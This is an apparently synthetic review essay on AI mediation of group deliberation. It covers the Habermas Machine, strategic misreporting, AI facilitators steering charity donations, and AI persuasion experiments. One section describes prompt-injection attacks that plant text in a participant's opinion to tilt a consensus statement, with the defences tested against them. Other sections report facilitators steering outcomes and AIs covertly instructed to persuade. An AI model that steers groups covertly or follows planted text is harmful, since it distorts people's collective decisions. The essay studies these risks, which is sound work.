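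### Speaking and being heard

The relay got the juniors' objections to the group, but to be heard, the juniors also needed the seniors to consider those objections and respond. The seniors could have done that and still preferred the safe candidate, so the share of decisions that went their way (80%) doesn't measure how well they listened. A better measure would be how often they gave a reason for rejecting an objection, compared with how often they carried on without responding.

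A junior deciding whether to use a relay has to weigh protection against influence. Suppose changing the group's mind is worth 10 units to the junior, and an open objection would succeed 30% of the time and a relayed one 5%. Ignoring retaliation, speaking openly is worth 3 units on average and using the relay 0.5, so the junior should use the relay only if the expected punishment for speaking openly is greater than 2.5 units. Lee and colleagues give similar advice without the numbers. They think a relay might be worthwhile in organisations that punish dissent severely, but wouldn't make it the default where people can object at a manageable risk.

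A relay would be more useful if it were harder to ignore. Lee and colleagues propose that groups respond to the AI's points before making a decision, for example with a short reply from each member or an updated rating of the options. The seniors would then have to address the junior's argument without knowing whose it was. But they might give only a token reply, and they would also have to spend time on objections the AI had invented to help hide the author. They may also have to approve the system before it can be used. Lee and Lee note that the organisations that most need such tools may be the least likely to adopt them, or may adopt them in ways that serve the majority.

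Another option is to say truthfully that the message comes from a member of the group. Several participants told Lee and colleagues that they might have paid more attention if the messages had seemed to come from a person. The obvious next experiment would show seniors the same objections, attributed to the AI, an unnamed member or the junior, and compare their responses.

In a committee of four, attributing a doubt to "an unnamed member" would reveal that it came from the junior, but anonymity offers more protection in a larger group. Hayne and colleagues describe a field study of seven groups with 13 to 26 members who had known one another for five years on average. People correctly identified who wrote only 12% of anonymous comments, though that was still twice the rate expected by chance. The hiring committee could give the junior some of this protection by asking the whole department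 for comments before it meets. The seniors would know that a colleague had doubts about their candidate, but the junior would be only one of twenty people who might have raised them.

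## Turning private opinions into a group statement

The seniors could ignore a relayed objection because it was just another message in the chat. An AI can also combine everyone's private opinions into a draft statement that the whole group votes on. Voters then have to read any part of a dissenter's argument that remains in the draft.

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, call it a caucus mediator because participants deal only with the machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who they say held that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

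### How the machine writes a statement

A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. A version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, uses these opinions to draft 16 possible group statements. A second, much smaller model, trained on the rankings of earlier participants, uses each person's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each draft. The system turns these predictions into a ranking of the drafts for each person, then uses the rankings to hold a simulated election.

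The group sees only the winners of several such elections and ranks them in a real vote. Each person then writes a private critique of the statement that ranked highest. The machine uses the opinions and critiques to draft revised statements, and the group votes again. Finally, everyone chooses between the original winning statement and the revised one. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. A draft that beats every other draft wins. Sometimes majorities prefer the first draft to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. When this happens with three drafts, the method in effect disregards the narrowest of these majorities.

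Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho have to agree on how often their team should come into the office, and the machine has written three drafts. It predicts how much each person will agree with each draft, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Draft | Ana | Ben | Cho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office: everyone comes in every day | 9 (first) | 3 (third) | 2 (third) |
| Trial: two days a week, with a review after six months | 6 (second) | 8 (first) | 6 (second) |
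| Choice: people decide for themselves | 1 (third) | 5 (second) | 8 (first) |

Ben and Cho prefer Trial to Office, and Ana and Ben prefer Trial to Choice, so Trial beats each alternative by two votes to one. Ana might then write in her critique that new staff learn little when nobody is around. A revised draft could keep the two days but ask new staff to come in for four during their first three months, and the group would choose between the two versions.

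*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine infers people's preferences instead of asking for them. If it infers the wrong preferences from Cho's paragraph, it may discard a draft that Cho would have loved, and the group can't restore it in the real vote. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. These errors matter a great deal because the simulated election, which relies on the inferred preferences, contributed more than any other part of the system to producing statements that groups endorsed.

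### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes them all as a representative sample, but only 200 were part of one. The others came from an online recruitment platform.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups. They randomly chose one member of each group as mediator, trained that person to write group statements, and offered a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

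The machine's lead was modest, and the human mediators were amateurs. The experiment also had no critique round, so the human mediators couldn't revise their drafts in response to objections. Critiques made the machine's statements more popular and might have done the same for the human ones. Participants tended to like longer statements, and the machine's were longer (126 words compared with 105), but participants' stronger endorsement of them held up after the researchers controlled for length.

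A separate group of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority view. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The machine's advantage in speed is clearer, since it wrote in seconds what took a person several minutes. A system built on a current model might also beat amateurs by a wider margin than this machine, which was built on Chinchilla.

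The 1,692 participants in three further sets of groups preferred the revised statement to the original 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. To test whether people liked it better just because they had put work into it, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques but withheld the critiques from the machine for some statements. Participants still ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, so the critiques themselves were useful.

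Groups were also less divided afterwards. On each issue, the majority's lead over the minority grew by about eight percentage points on average (a group split four to one has a lead of 60 points). In the first set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Their groups were as divided afterwards as before, so reading other people's views was evidently not enough to reduce division. But these participants could not reply to what they read, so the result doesn't show that the machine reduces division more than a conversation would. They also had no critique round, so some of the machine's effect may come from the extra time people spent on each question. Opinions converged similarly in rounds where groups had preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, which suggests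 that a good common statement matters more than whether an AI wrote it.

People can agree with a statement while hiding doubts, but pressure to conform was probably weaker here than in a meeting, because participants recorded their positions in a survey rather than in front of the group. In 60% of rounds, participants said their view had not changed. Yet in two-thirds of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. The machine may have put their view better than they had, or they may have thought more about the question. Some may also have been guarded when they wrote their original opinion.

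### What happens to the minority

About 77% of the rounds in the main experiments began with some disagreement. To see whose views got into the statements, Tessler and colleagues used software to convert each text into numbers and place it on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated how much the minority's opinions contributed to the position of the group's statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. According to the researchers, the first statement leans towards the majority, which prompts critiques from the minority, and the revision makes concessions to them.

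A text's place on the line correlated at 0.64 with the position its author gave in the survey, so the measure missed a good deal of what people thought. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

Even if the machine does well on average, it can still override a minority in a particular case. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out that the Schulze method is majoritarian, so a slight majority can impose a statement that everyone else detests. In their example, a language model writes 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority. If people see the neutral summaries as interchangeable, the insulting one wins when a slight majority prefers it.

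A proposed guarantee called the proportional veto core gives every subgroup a veto in proportion to its size. A subgroup with 30% of the members can block a statement if they all prefer at least 70% of the possible alternatives to it. In the hiring committee, the junior is a quarter of the group and could block any statement they ranked below more than three-quarters of the alternatives. The junior could therefore keep out the statements they found most objectionable, but if most of the drafts favoured the seniors' candidate, the junior could not block that choice. The alternatives therefore have to come from a source that the members accept as fair.

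### The test for bias

The 200 people in the representative sample took part in a virtual citizens' assembly, which met for an hour a week for three weeks in April and May 2023. All its groups discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether they moved in the same direction, and they tended to on five of the questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42% to 57%, so the shifts did not all favour one political side. Views on Brexit did not change.

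Separate groups could move the same way because the better arguments favour one side, or because the machine is biased towards that side. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers tested whether groups moved further towards "agree" when more of their statements leaned towards "agree". They found no significant relationship (p = 0.15).

This makes a strong, simple slant unlikely, but the test could have missed a moderate one. The test also reduces each statement to a single position between agreement and disagreement, so it would miss the slant in a statement that sat exactly in the middle but gave one side its best argument and the other its weakest. An AI that joins a live discussion can influence the result. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), AI facilitators shifted how groups divided money between charities without significantly increasing consensus.

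### After the first experiments

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the comparison with human mediators. In January 2026, Tessler and colleagues still listed as an open question whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes were real.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a public deployment, a website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can later join discussions on other topics without asking the user again. The agents write opinions, propose group statements and rank them, and the Schulze method combines their rankings to pick the winner. By the time of the paper, the site had hosted 140 deliberations and gathered 2,404 opinions.

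Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than opinions based on an interview about the topic, although only 33 opinions were based on interviews. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions based on notes began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suspect that these opinions reflected the model's ideas rather than the users'. Users could correct what an agent had said for them, but only 8 of 91 ever revised an opinion. An agent like this can't pass on a doubt that its user never told it about, and the user may not find out that it has spoken for them.

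The same study found that popular statements tended to be vague. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement, with AI models as judges. Agents were most likely to recognise the statement produced by the site's own method as representing their users. Asking a single model to be specific produced the most practical statement, but fewer agents recognised it. For a dissenter, the specific reason is often what matters most. "Some members have concerns about experience" is easier to endorse than "the experienced candidate has lost three good people in two years", but it is much less useful to the committee.

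### Whether private input made people candid

Tessler and colleagues (2026) argue that people who do not interact directly escape the pressure to give socially desirable answers and may be more open about their true feelings. The AI won't judge them, and nobody else needs to know which view is theirs. The paper presents this as an advantage of the design but gives no data for it.

No experiment with the Habermas Machine appears to have measured whether participants wrote what they really thought. The main text of the 2024 article reports how people rated the statements and how their positions changed, but includes no measure of candor. According to the 2026 paper, participants in the earlier experiments said in a survey that they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular viewpoint. This is encouraging about the later stages of the process, but it is weak evidence about what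 people left out of their opinions at the start, because someone who feels no pressure while reading a statement may still have written a safe answer.

The claim is plausible, because people in the virtual-interviewer experiment worried less about making a good impression when they thought no human was listening. But the people who used the Habermas Machine were mostly strangers discussing national politics online, so they had little reason to fear one another anyway. They also knew researchers were collecting their answers, so someone with an unpopular view on asylum might have softened it to avoid making a bad impression on the researchers.

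A direct test would ask everyone the same questions and vary only what they are told about their opinion: that it will appear under their name, that it will appear anonymously, or that only the AI will read it. Researchers could also give participants facts they have a reason to hide, then see who withholds them. The existing data might allow a rough first comparison, because the people who rated one another's opinions wrote for human readers, while those in the main experiments wrote for the AI. If both groups knew this when they wrote, a researcher could check whether the opinions written for the AI were blunter.

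People may be more candid with a machine they believe is neutral, but that belief may be mistaken. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in response to the study that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood design choices such as how it ranks statements and how its developers tuned the models. For example, someone might confide in a machine because it seems to have no opinions, without realising that its developers decided how much a lone objection should count.

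### Agreement without conversation

Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the process the machine runs isn't deliberation. Participants write twice and evaluate statements twice, always alone, so they can't defend an argument to another member or ask for a justification. The machine also takes their preferences as given, whereas deliberation is supposed to help people work out what they ought to want.

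Palomo Hernández also argues that the design makes agreement compulsory. A real discussion can end with members recognising that their positions are irreconcilable, but the machine fails unless it produces a statement that people endorse. On this reading of Habermas, people who deliberate must be open to agreement but need not reach it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* attributes a similar criticism to Volpe, who thinks that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation.

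In *Computation and Deliberation*, published on BLOG@CACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra also objects that the machine removes disagreements and emotional reactions, which help people understand what others value. The experiments measured agreement but not whether participants came to trust or respect one another. Without that second measurement, Sætra argues, we can't tell whether people resolved their differences or just found wording that covered them up.

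Tessler and colleagues respond to this kind of criticism in their 2026 paper, without naming Palomo Hernández. They concede that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely absent when people never meet. They consider it an open empirical question whether a group needs these to write a good proposal or to stand by it later. They also say that common ground can include an agreed account of a disagreement, such as "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". The statement is a non-binding proposal for further discussion. A process that thousands can join may also be fairer to people who would never get a seat at a face-to-face assembly.

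Their point about recording disagreement is a good answer to the charge that the machine must force a consensus. But the developers trained it on what people endorsed, which doesn't particularly encourage it to report that a group is deadlocked. The complaint about missing conversation is harder to answer. If deliberation is defined as an exchange of reasons, this is a very limited form of it. Ana's worry about new starters can reach Ben through the revised statement, but he can't ask how many have struggled, and she can't correct him if he misunderstands.

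The lack of direct contact also appeals to someone who is afraid to speak, because a junior member can present a reason to senior members without having to argue with them. A committee could restore some conversation by using the AI's statement as the agenda for a meeting, but anyone who defended a point there would probably reveal that they had raised it.

### Whether it pays to be honest

People may also misstate their opinions to get their way, even when they have nothing to fear. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine treats input as sincere, and that people who misrepresent their opinions could distort the group's statement.

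How much people can gain by exaggerating depends on how the system counts opinions. Suppose it added up the scores in the table about office attendance. Trial would get 20 points, and Office and Choice would get 14 each. If Cho exaggerated by giving Choice 10 points and the other options none, Choice would win with 16 points to Trial's 14 and Office's 12. Cho would gain, and the other participants would learn to exaggerate too.

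The same exaggeration doesn't work under the Schulze method, because Cho already ranks Choice first and claiming to like it more doesn't change the order. This is one reason Tessler and colleagues prefer rankings to scores. Another is that scores require the questionable assumption that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's. But a ranking doesn't show how strong a preference is, so if Ana would have to resign under Choice, her ranking wouldn't reflect that.

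Lying can still be useful when people submit rankings. Cho can claim to prefer Office to Trial when the opposite is true. Office then beats Trial, Trial beats Choice and Choice beats Office, each by two votes to one, so all three are tied. If a random draw breaks the tie, Cho has a one in three chance of getting daily attendance. By Cho's own scores, the draw averages 5.3, less than the 6 that Trial would give for certain.

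Dev and Eve now join the group. Dev ranks the drafts as Ben does. Eve wants Choice and ranks Trial last, because she thinks a half-and-half arrangement combines the drawbacks of the other two. If everyone is honest, Trial still wins, beating each alternative by three votes to two. If Cho tells the same lie as before, Office beats Trial three to two, Trial beats Choice three to two, and Choice beats Office four to one. The Schulze method then produces a tie between Trial and Choice. Cho gets at least Trial and perhaps Choice, so this time lying can't leave Cho worse off.

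No design can entirely remove such opportunities to gain by misreporting. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that always pick one winner from people's rankings. If at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, either the rule always gives one particular person their favourite, or someone can sometimes do better by misreporting their ranking.

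The theorem doesn't show that these situations are common, or that people will recognise them. Cho needed to know how four other people would rank three drafts. In the Habermas Machine, members write their first opinions without seeing anyone else's, which makes such rankings hard to predict. Predicting them gets easier after the first group statement appears, and is easier still on a committee whose members have worked together for years. Tessler and colleagues warn that people who use the machine repeatedly may learn to manipulate it.

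Written opinions complicate matters further because they are not rankings. A person's paragraph affects both which drafts the machine writes and how it predicts that person's vote. Gibbard's version of the theorem covers procedures in which people choose any kind of action, including what to write. It shows that unless one person can dictate the result, no such procedure with three or more possible outcomes gives everyone a move that is best whatever the others do. It also isn't obvious which paragraph would be the honest one, since two truthful accounts of the same view can stress different things.

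Gibbard's result has exceptions. It assumes that the same inputs always lead to the same outcome, but a language model usually involves some chance. Picking one member at random and adopting that person's favourite statement would give everyone a reason to be honest, but it wouldn't be a way to find common ground. Honesty can also be safe when the options lie on a single scale and everyone prefers those nearer their own ideal. Suppose five people want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 days a week in the office. If the group adopts the middle answer, the result is 2. The person who wants 3 can't raise it by claiming to want 5, because the middle answer would still be 2. If the group adopts the average, the same claim raises the result from 2 to 2.4.

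The Habermas Machine's statements may be closer to an average of the members' opinions than to the median opinion. The researchers placed statements and opinions on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". They found that 96% of the statements fell within the range of the members' opinions, and they modelled the statements as a weighted average of those opinions. If that model is roughly right, a person can move the statement toward their view by writing a more extreme opinion than they hold. The group's vote limits this effect, since a statement too far from most members' opinions will lose to another draft.

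Critiques may give people a reason to feign dissent. The minority made up 29% of the members but had a weight of 0.36 in the revised statement, so each person in it counted for about 1.4 times as much as each person in the majority. This is an average, not a rule built into the machine, and the extra weight may well be good when the objections are sincere. But a member who broadly likes a statement and wants one detail changed may do better by attacking the whole statement than by writing "fine, apart from the second sentence". If everyone did this, the machine could no longer separate serious objections from bargaining positions.

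Researchers could measure how much people misstate their opinions to influence the group statement by assigning each participant a goal and paying them according to how close the final statement comes to it. They could then compare each person's written opinion with the assigned goal.

Other designs reward truthfulness about facts. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) describes a way to summarise several sources while leaving out those with low reliability scores. With enough claims to check, truthful sources do better than those that misreport a substantial share. Opinions are harder to check. Someone who disagrees with everybody else may be sincere, and a system that treated disagreement as a sign of unreliability would penalise the people whose views are most needed.

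### Text written for the machine

A participant can also try to influence the model without expressing an opinion. Language models receive both instructions and information as text, so a participant can write an answer meant to make the model favour one side or disregard the other participants. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested this with opinions from the British experiments. Seven fairly small language models wrote consensus statements directly from groups' opinions on 62 policy questions. Gudiño-Rosero then replaced one opinion in each group with planted text and checked whether the statement's position on the policy (agree, disagree or ambiguous) changed.

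A single planted text often changed the result, especially when the group was evenly divided. When the text supported a policy, 79% of ambiguous statements and 58% of opposing ones changed to favour it. Text against a policy worked less often, turning 49% of ambiguous statements and 35% of favourable ones into opposition. This weakness is worse because closely divided groups most need a fair mediator.

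Gudiño-Rosero then tried to protect one of the models, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B, in three stages. Without any defence, planted text changed 57.9% of the statements. Adding a second model to remove suspicious text lowered this to 47.7%. Reducing each remaining opinion to a stance and a short list of reasons lowered it to 41.6%. Training the model to count how many people were on each side before writing made the largest difference, lowering the figure to 20.2%.

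The small effect of the first stage is surprising, because the detector caught more than 99% of the planted texts and flagged no genuine opinions. Part of the remaining problem was probably that the model was already bad at counting and summarising opinions, which would explain why training it to count helped so much. The full defence also changed about 15% of statements when nobody had planted anything. Someone who knows which detector a system uses can look for text that it misses, so results against known attacks may not last.

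The experiments did not test the Habermas Machine, which might be harder to manipulate than these models because it writes many drafts, holds a simulated election among them, and then has the members vote. The members would probably notice a statement that had nothing to do with their opinions, but they might miss one that slightly favored one side of a close question, particularly if the planted text had affected every draft they could choose from.

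The most effective defence also disadvantages dissenters, because it trains the model to follow the majority and treats any departure from the majority's position as an error. The Habermas Machine's revised statements, by contrast, gave the minority more weight than its share of the group. A mediator that closely follows the majority is harder to manipulate, but it is also less likely to change a statement in response to one person's honest and well-argued objection.

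## How an AI facilitator can steer a group

An AI mediator can change what a group decides without lying. Steering is a mediator's influence on what the group concludes, as distinct from how well it discusses. It need not be deliberate, because a mediator has to choose what to ask next, and almost any choice helps some options more than others.

Suppose three managers of a public library have $60,000 to divide between repairing the roof and opening in the evenings. Ruth wants to spend most of it on the roof, Ivan on evening opening, and Nora hasn't decided. An AI facilitator that leaned towards the roof could write any of the following lines.

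| What the facilitator chooses | A line that favours the roof | How it helps the roof |
|---|---|---|
| Which question to ask | "How much does the roof need?" | Evening opening gets whatever is left |
| Whom to prompt | "Ruth, what did the surveyor tell you?" | Ruth makes her case again while Ivan waits |
| What to leave out of a summary | "So the roof leaks, and evening staff are expensive." | Ivan's point that students can't come before five disappears |
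| Which compromise to propose | "Could everyone live with $45,000 for the roof?" | People now haggle around $45,000, though $30,000 is a compromise too |
| When to declare agreement | "It sounds as if we've settled this." | Ivan was still typing |

Human chairs do all these things too, sometimes on purpose. But a biased chair affects one committee, and the next committee's chair may lean the other way. If thousands of committees use the same model, it could steer them all in the same direction without any of them noticing.

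### Dividing real money between charities

Aaron Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for this kind of influence in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. In November 2025, 879 people completed one of two studies in groups of three. Each group held three text discussions, each about how to divide money among a different three of nine charities. Everyone privately proposed a percentage split, discussed it with the group for five minutes, and then privately entered a final split. The charities received $7,200 in total, and groups whose members agreed more closely had more say in where it went.

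The first study compared three models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Its 204 participants had each model as facilitator once, in random order. The models' only instructions were to help the group explore its options and agree on exact percentages.

In the second study, 675 people had one discussion without a facilitator and two with Gemini. In one of the Gemini discussions, it summarised people's views and pointed out common ground. In the other, it stepped in when it detected a problem, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons. Gemini was instructed not to introduce its own ideas in either discussion.

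Neither facilitator significantly improved agreement compared with having none. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 28.9 points during discussions without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarising facilitator and 26.4 with the one that looked for problems. The facilitators had little room to improve agreement, because at least half of the discussions without one ended in complete agreement.

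But some charities' shares did change. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less when the facilitator looked for problems than when there was no facilitator, and 3.8 points less when it summarised. Three charities shared the money in each discussion, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of the average share of 33%. In the first study, an animal welfare charity received more with Gemini than in discussions without a facilitator, but those discussions must have come from the second study, because the first had none.

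Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators did this mainly by repeating what participants had proposed. An unusual split has more influence once a facilitator has restated it, and later proposals may stay close to it. In one discussion, a participant suggested giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to housing for orphans. Another preferred giving 50% to each animal charity and nothing to the orphans, but added, "I can definitely change". Gemini proposed the second split to the group, asked each person to confirm it, and announced a unanimous decision less than three minutes after the discussion began. It had also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for giving the orphans a small share, and nobody did. The participants seemed pleased with the result, so it is hard to know whether Gemini changed their decision or only helped them reach it sooner.

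GPT-5 mini was more intrusive in another discussion. It offered three ready-made splits before anyone had said more than hello, and one participant picked one. Later a participant wrote "go 40-40-20" and then explained that the 20 was for the rainforest charity. The facilitator counted the 20 as 40, so its combined proposal gave that charity 21% instead of about 14%. Time ran out four seconds later. The researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how often such things happened.

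The analyses of agreement and of which facilitator people preferred were planned. The analyses of shifts in charities' shares and of conversation patterns were exploratory, and the researchers had not chosen the number of participants with them in mind. Nine charities and two kinds of facilitator gave 18 shares to compare, so a few might differ by chance. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the women's charity, so chance is a less likely explanation for that result, though still a possible one.

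Every group discussed each charity once, so it came up in only about 75 discussions of each kind. Both drops for the women's charity are relative to the same discussions without a facilitator. If those groups happened to be unusually generous to it, both facilitators would appear to have reduced its share. Comparing people's final splits with their own initial ones would help to rule this out. Group members also influence one another, so a test that treated them as independent would overstate the certainty of the result.

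Repetition also doesn't explain why this charity lost money rather than gaining it. The result is better evidence that a facilitator without a hidden agenda can change where real money goes than that Gemini is biased against women's charities.

Five minutes is a realistic length for a quick committee vote or a morning team meeting, and few organisations would pay a human facilitator for either. But it is too short to show whether a facilitator's influence would build up over an hour or fade as people learned to push back. The participants were also strangers with little to argue about. People with firmer views might resist a suggested split, though a longer discussion would give the facilitator more chances to suggest one. The study had no human facilitators, so it doesn't show whether an AI steers more than a person would.

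### Feeling included

A facilitator could offset some of this influence by bringing quiet people into the discussion. In the second study, the facilitator that looked for problems made about 250 invitations to quieter members to speak. Yet the number of messages varied about as much between members of a group as it did without a facilitator, and people sent slightly fewer messages (14 per discussion instead of 15). Message counts are a crude measure, but they don't show that participation became more equal.

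Participants still preferred having a facilitator. In explaining why, 90 of those who chose the summarising version and 106 who chose the other version mentioned inclusion, with comments such as "made sure everyone was heard". People who preferred no facilitator did not. Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion.

The illusion may be weaker than that phrase suggests. After each discussion, participants rated how heard and understood they had felt. The average was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind of facilitator. The evidence that they felt more included therefore comes from comments by people who were already explaining why they liked the facilitator. The paper also states that participants trusted the process more, but it gives no figures, and the published questionnaire has no question about trust.

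Even so, a group's approval is a poor safeguard against steering. People who cared more about how the money was divided were less likely to prefer having no facilitator, so those with the most to lose from steering may be the most eager to have one. How much people like a mediator is also different from how much it influences them. In the charitable-giving experiments in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), changing an AI's emotional language or personality affected how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they gave.

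### When an AI argues for one side

The facilitators in the charity experiment had no instructions to favour a charity. A manager or software company could secretly instruct one to favour an option, so it matters how persuasive an AI is when it is told to persuade.

Experiments with one-to-one conversations suggest that an AI can be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The AI moved their agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus.

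The AI's main advantage seems to be how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and its conversations contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers limited its messages to roughly the length and speed of a debater's, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were bad at telling them apart.

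If the same is true in groups, a facilitator that writes a sentence or two should be much less able to persuade people than one that writes paragraphs. In the first charity study, Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote more than 500 words per discussion, roughly five times as much as the three participants combined. Participants preferred both to Claude Haiku, which wrote 226 words. A developer who follows users' preferences might therefore choose a facilitator with more opportunity to persuade them.

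The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That drop eases worries about lasting changes in public opinion, but it is much less reassuring for a committee that votes at the end of the meeting. However, the people in these conversations faced the persuader alone, while in a group Ivan can answer the facilitator's case for the roof and Nora can listen to both.

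The choice of model may matter too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that AI was more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

Hidden persuasion has been much less effective in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other voters used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their mind.

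The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. As an illustration, the researchers treated one survey question as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. The open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden arguments by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned. A facilitator doesn't have this problem, because everyone in the library meeting has come to talk about the roof and the evenings. Even among people who did receive the chatbot's arguments, though, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained case.

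A smaller test in the same project is closer to what a biased facilitator would do. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot for a week. It gave some of them a favourable picture and gave others a balance of pros and cons. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later. So a hidden slant had a noticeable effect on people who had come to discuss the subject, though a smaller one than the open attempt to persuade people about basic income.

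Users exposed to the hidden campaign also partly noticed it. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users did and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. That reaction might discourage a company that needs customers, but it would do less to restrain an employer whose staff have to use whatever the employer installs.

### What a mediator can do with people's reasons

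When an AI mediator interviews people privately, they tell it why they hold their views. If that information made its arguments much more persuasive, people would have good reason to tell it less.

Early studies disagreed about whether personal information makes an AI more persuasive. In a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, which *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises, GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. That comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the information. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had compared political messages that an AI tailored to individuals with generic messages from the same AI. They found no significant difference overall, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Does political microtargeting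 with large language models offer persuasive returns*.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of personalized AI persuasion. Across three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK talked with one of 19 models. Some models received the person's initial rating of the issue and a written explanation of it, much as a mediator would. Others also drew on details such as age and party. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, and no method of personalizing added more than 1 point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as it could.

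Tailoring can also backfire. Personalised appeals raised more for charity than generic ones in only one of the two studies in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026). In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. A mediator that misunderstood someone's reasons might therefore persuade them less than one that knew nothing about them.

However, one kind of personal information does seem to make an AI more persuasive. In *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), people told an AI which belief was central to their view on an issue. An argument against that belief changed their view more, and for longer, than an argument against a relevant belief they hadn't mentioned. This can be reconciled with the small effect of 0.43 points, because people usually give their reasons when they discuss a policy, so even a model that starts with no information about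 them soon gets it from the conversation. A private interview would give an AI mediator the same information before the group met.

A facilitator can also use private information to steer a group without persuading anyone. Suppose Ruth has told it that she would accept any split that gives the roof at least $35,000, and Ivan has told it that he would accept up to $45,000 for the roof. Nora would accept anything in between. All three will vote for any figure in that range, so the facilitator can move $5,000 from evening opening to the roof by proposing $45,000 instead of $40,000. If it didn't know Ivan's limit, it might propose $50,000 and be refused. Another advantage of Raiffa's approach to improving deals is that the outsider doesn't need to know anyone's bottom line.

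The facilitator can use a confided worry in much the same way. If Nora has privately said that she dreads finding staff for evening shifts, it might ask the whole group, "What would evening opening mean for the rota?" The question is fair and reveals nothing Nora said, but it raises the consideration most likely to turn her against Ivan's plan.

None of these persuasion experiments tested whether candor makes a group easier to steer, because they measured individual opinions rather than group decisions. On the evidence so far, candor probably makes steering easier mainly by showing the facilitator which proposals will pass and whose vote is uncertain, rather than by making its arguments much stronger. Researchers could test the effect of candor by giving a facilitator the same secret preference in every group but letting it read private interviews with the members in only half of them. If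 decisions moved further towards its preference in those groups, the members' candor would have helped the facilitator steer them.

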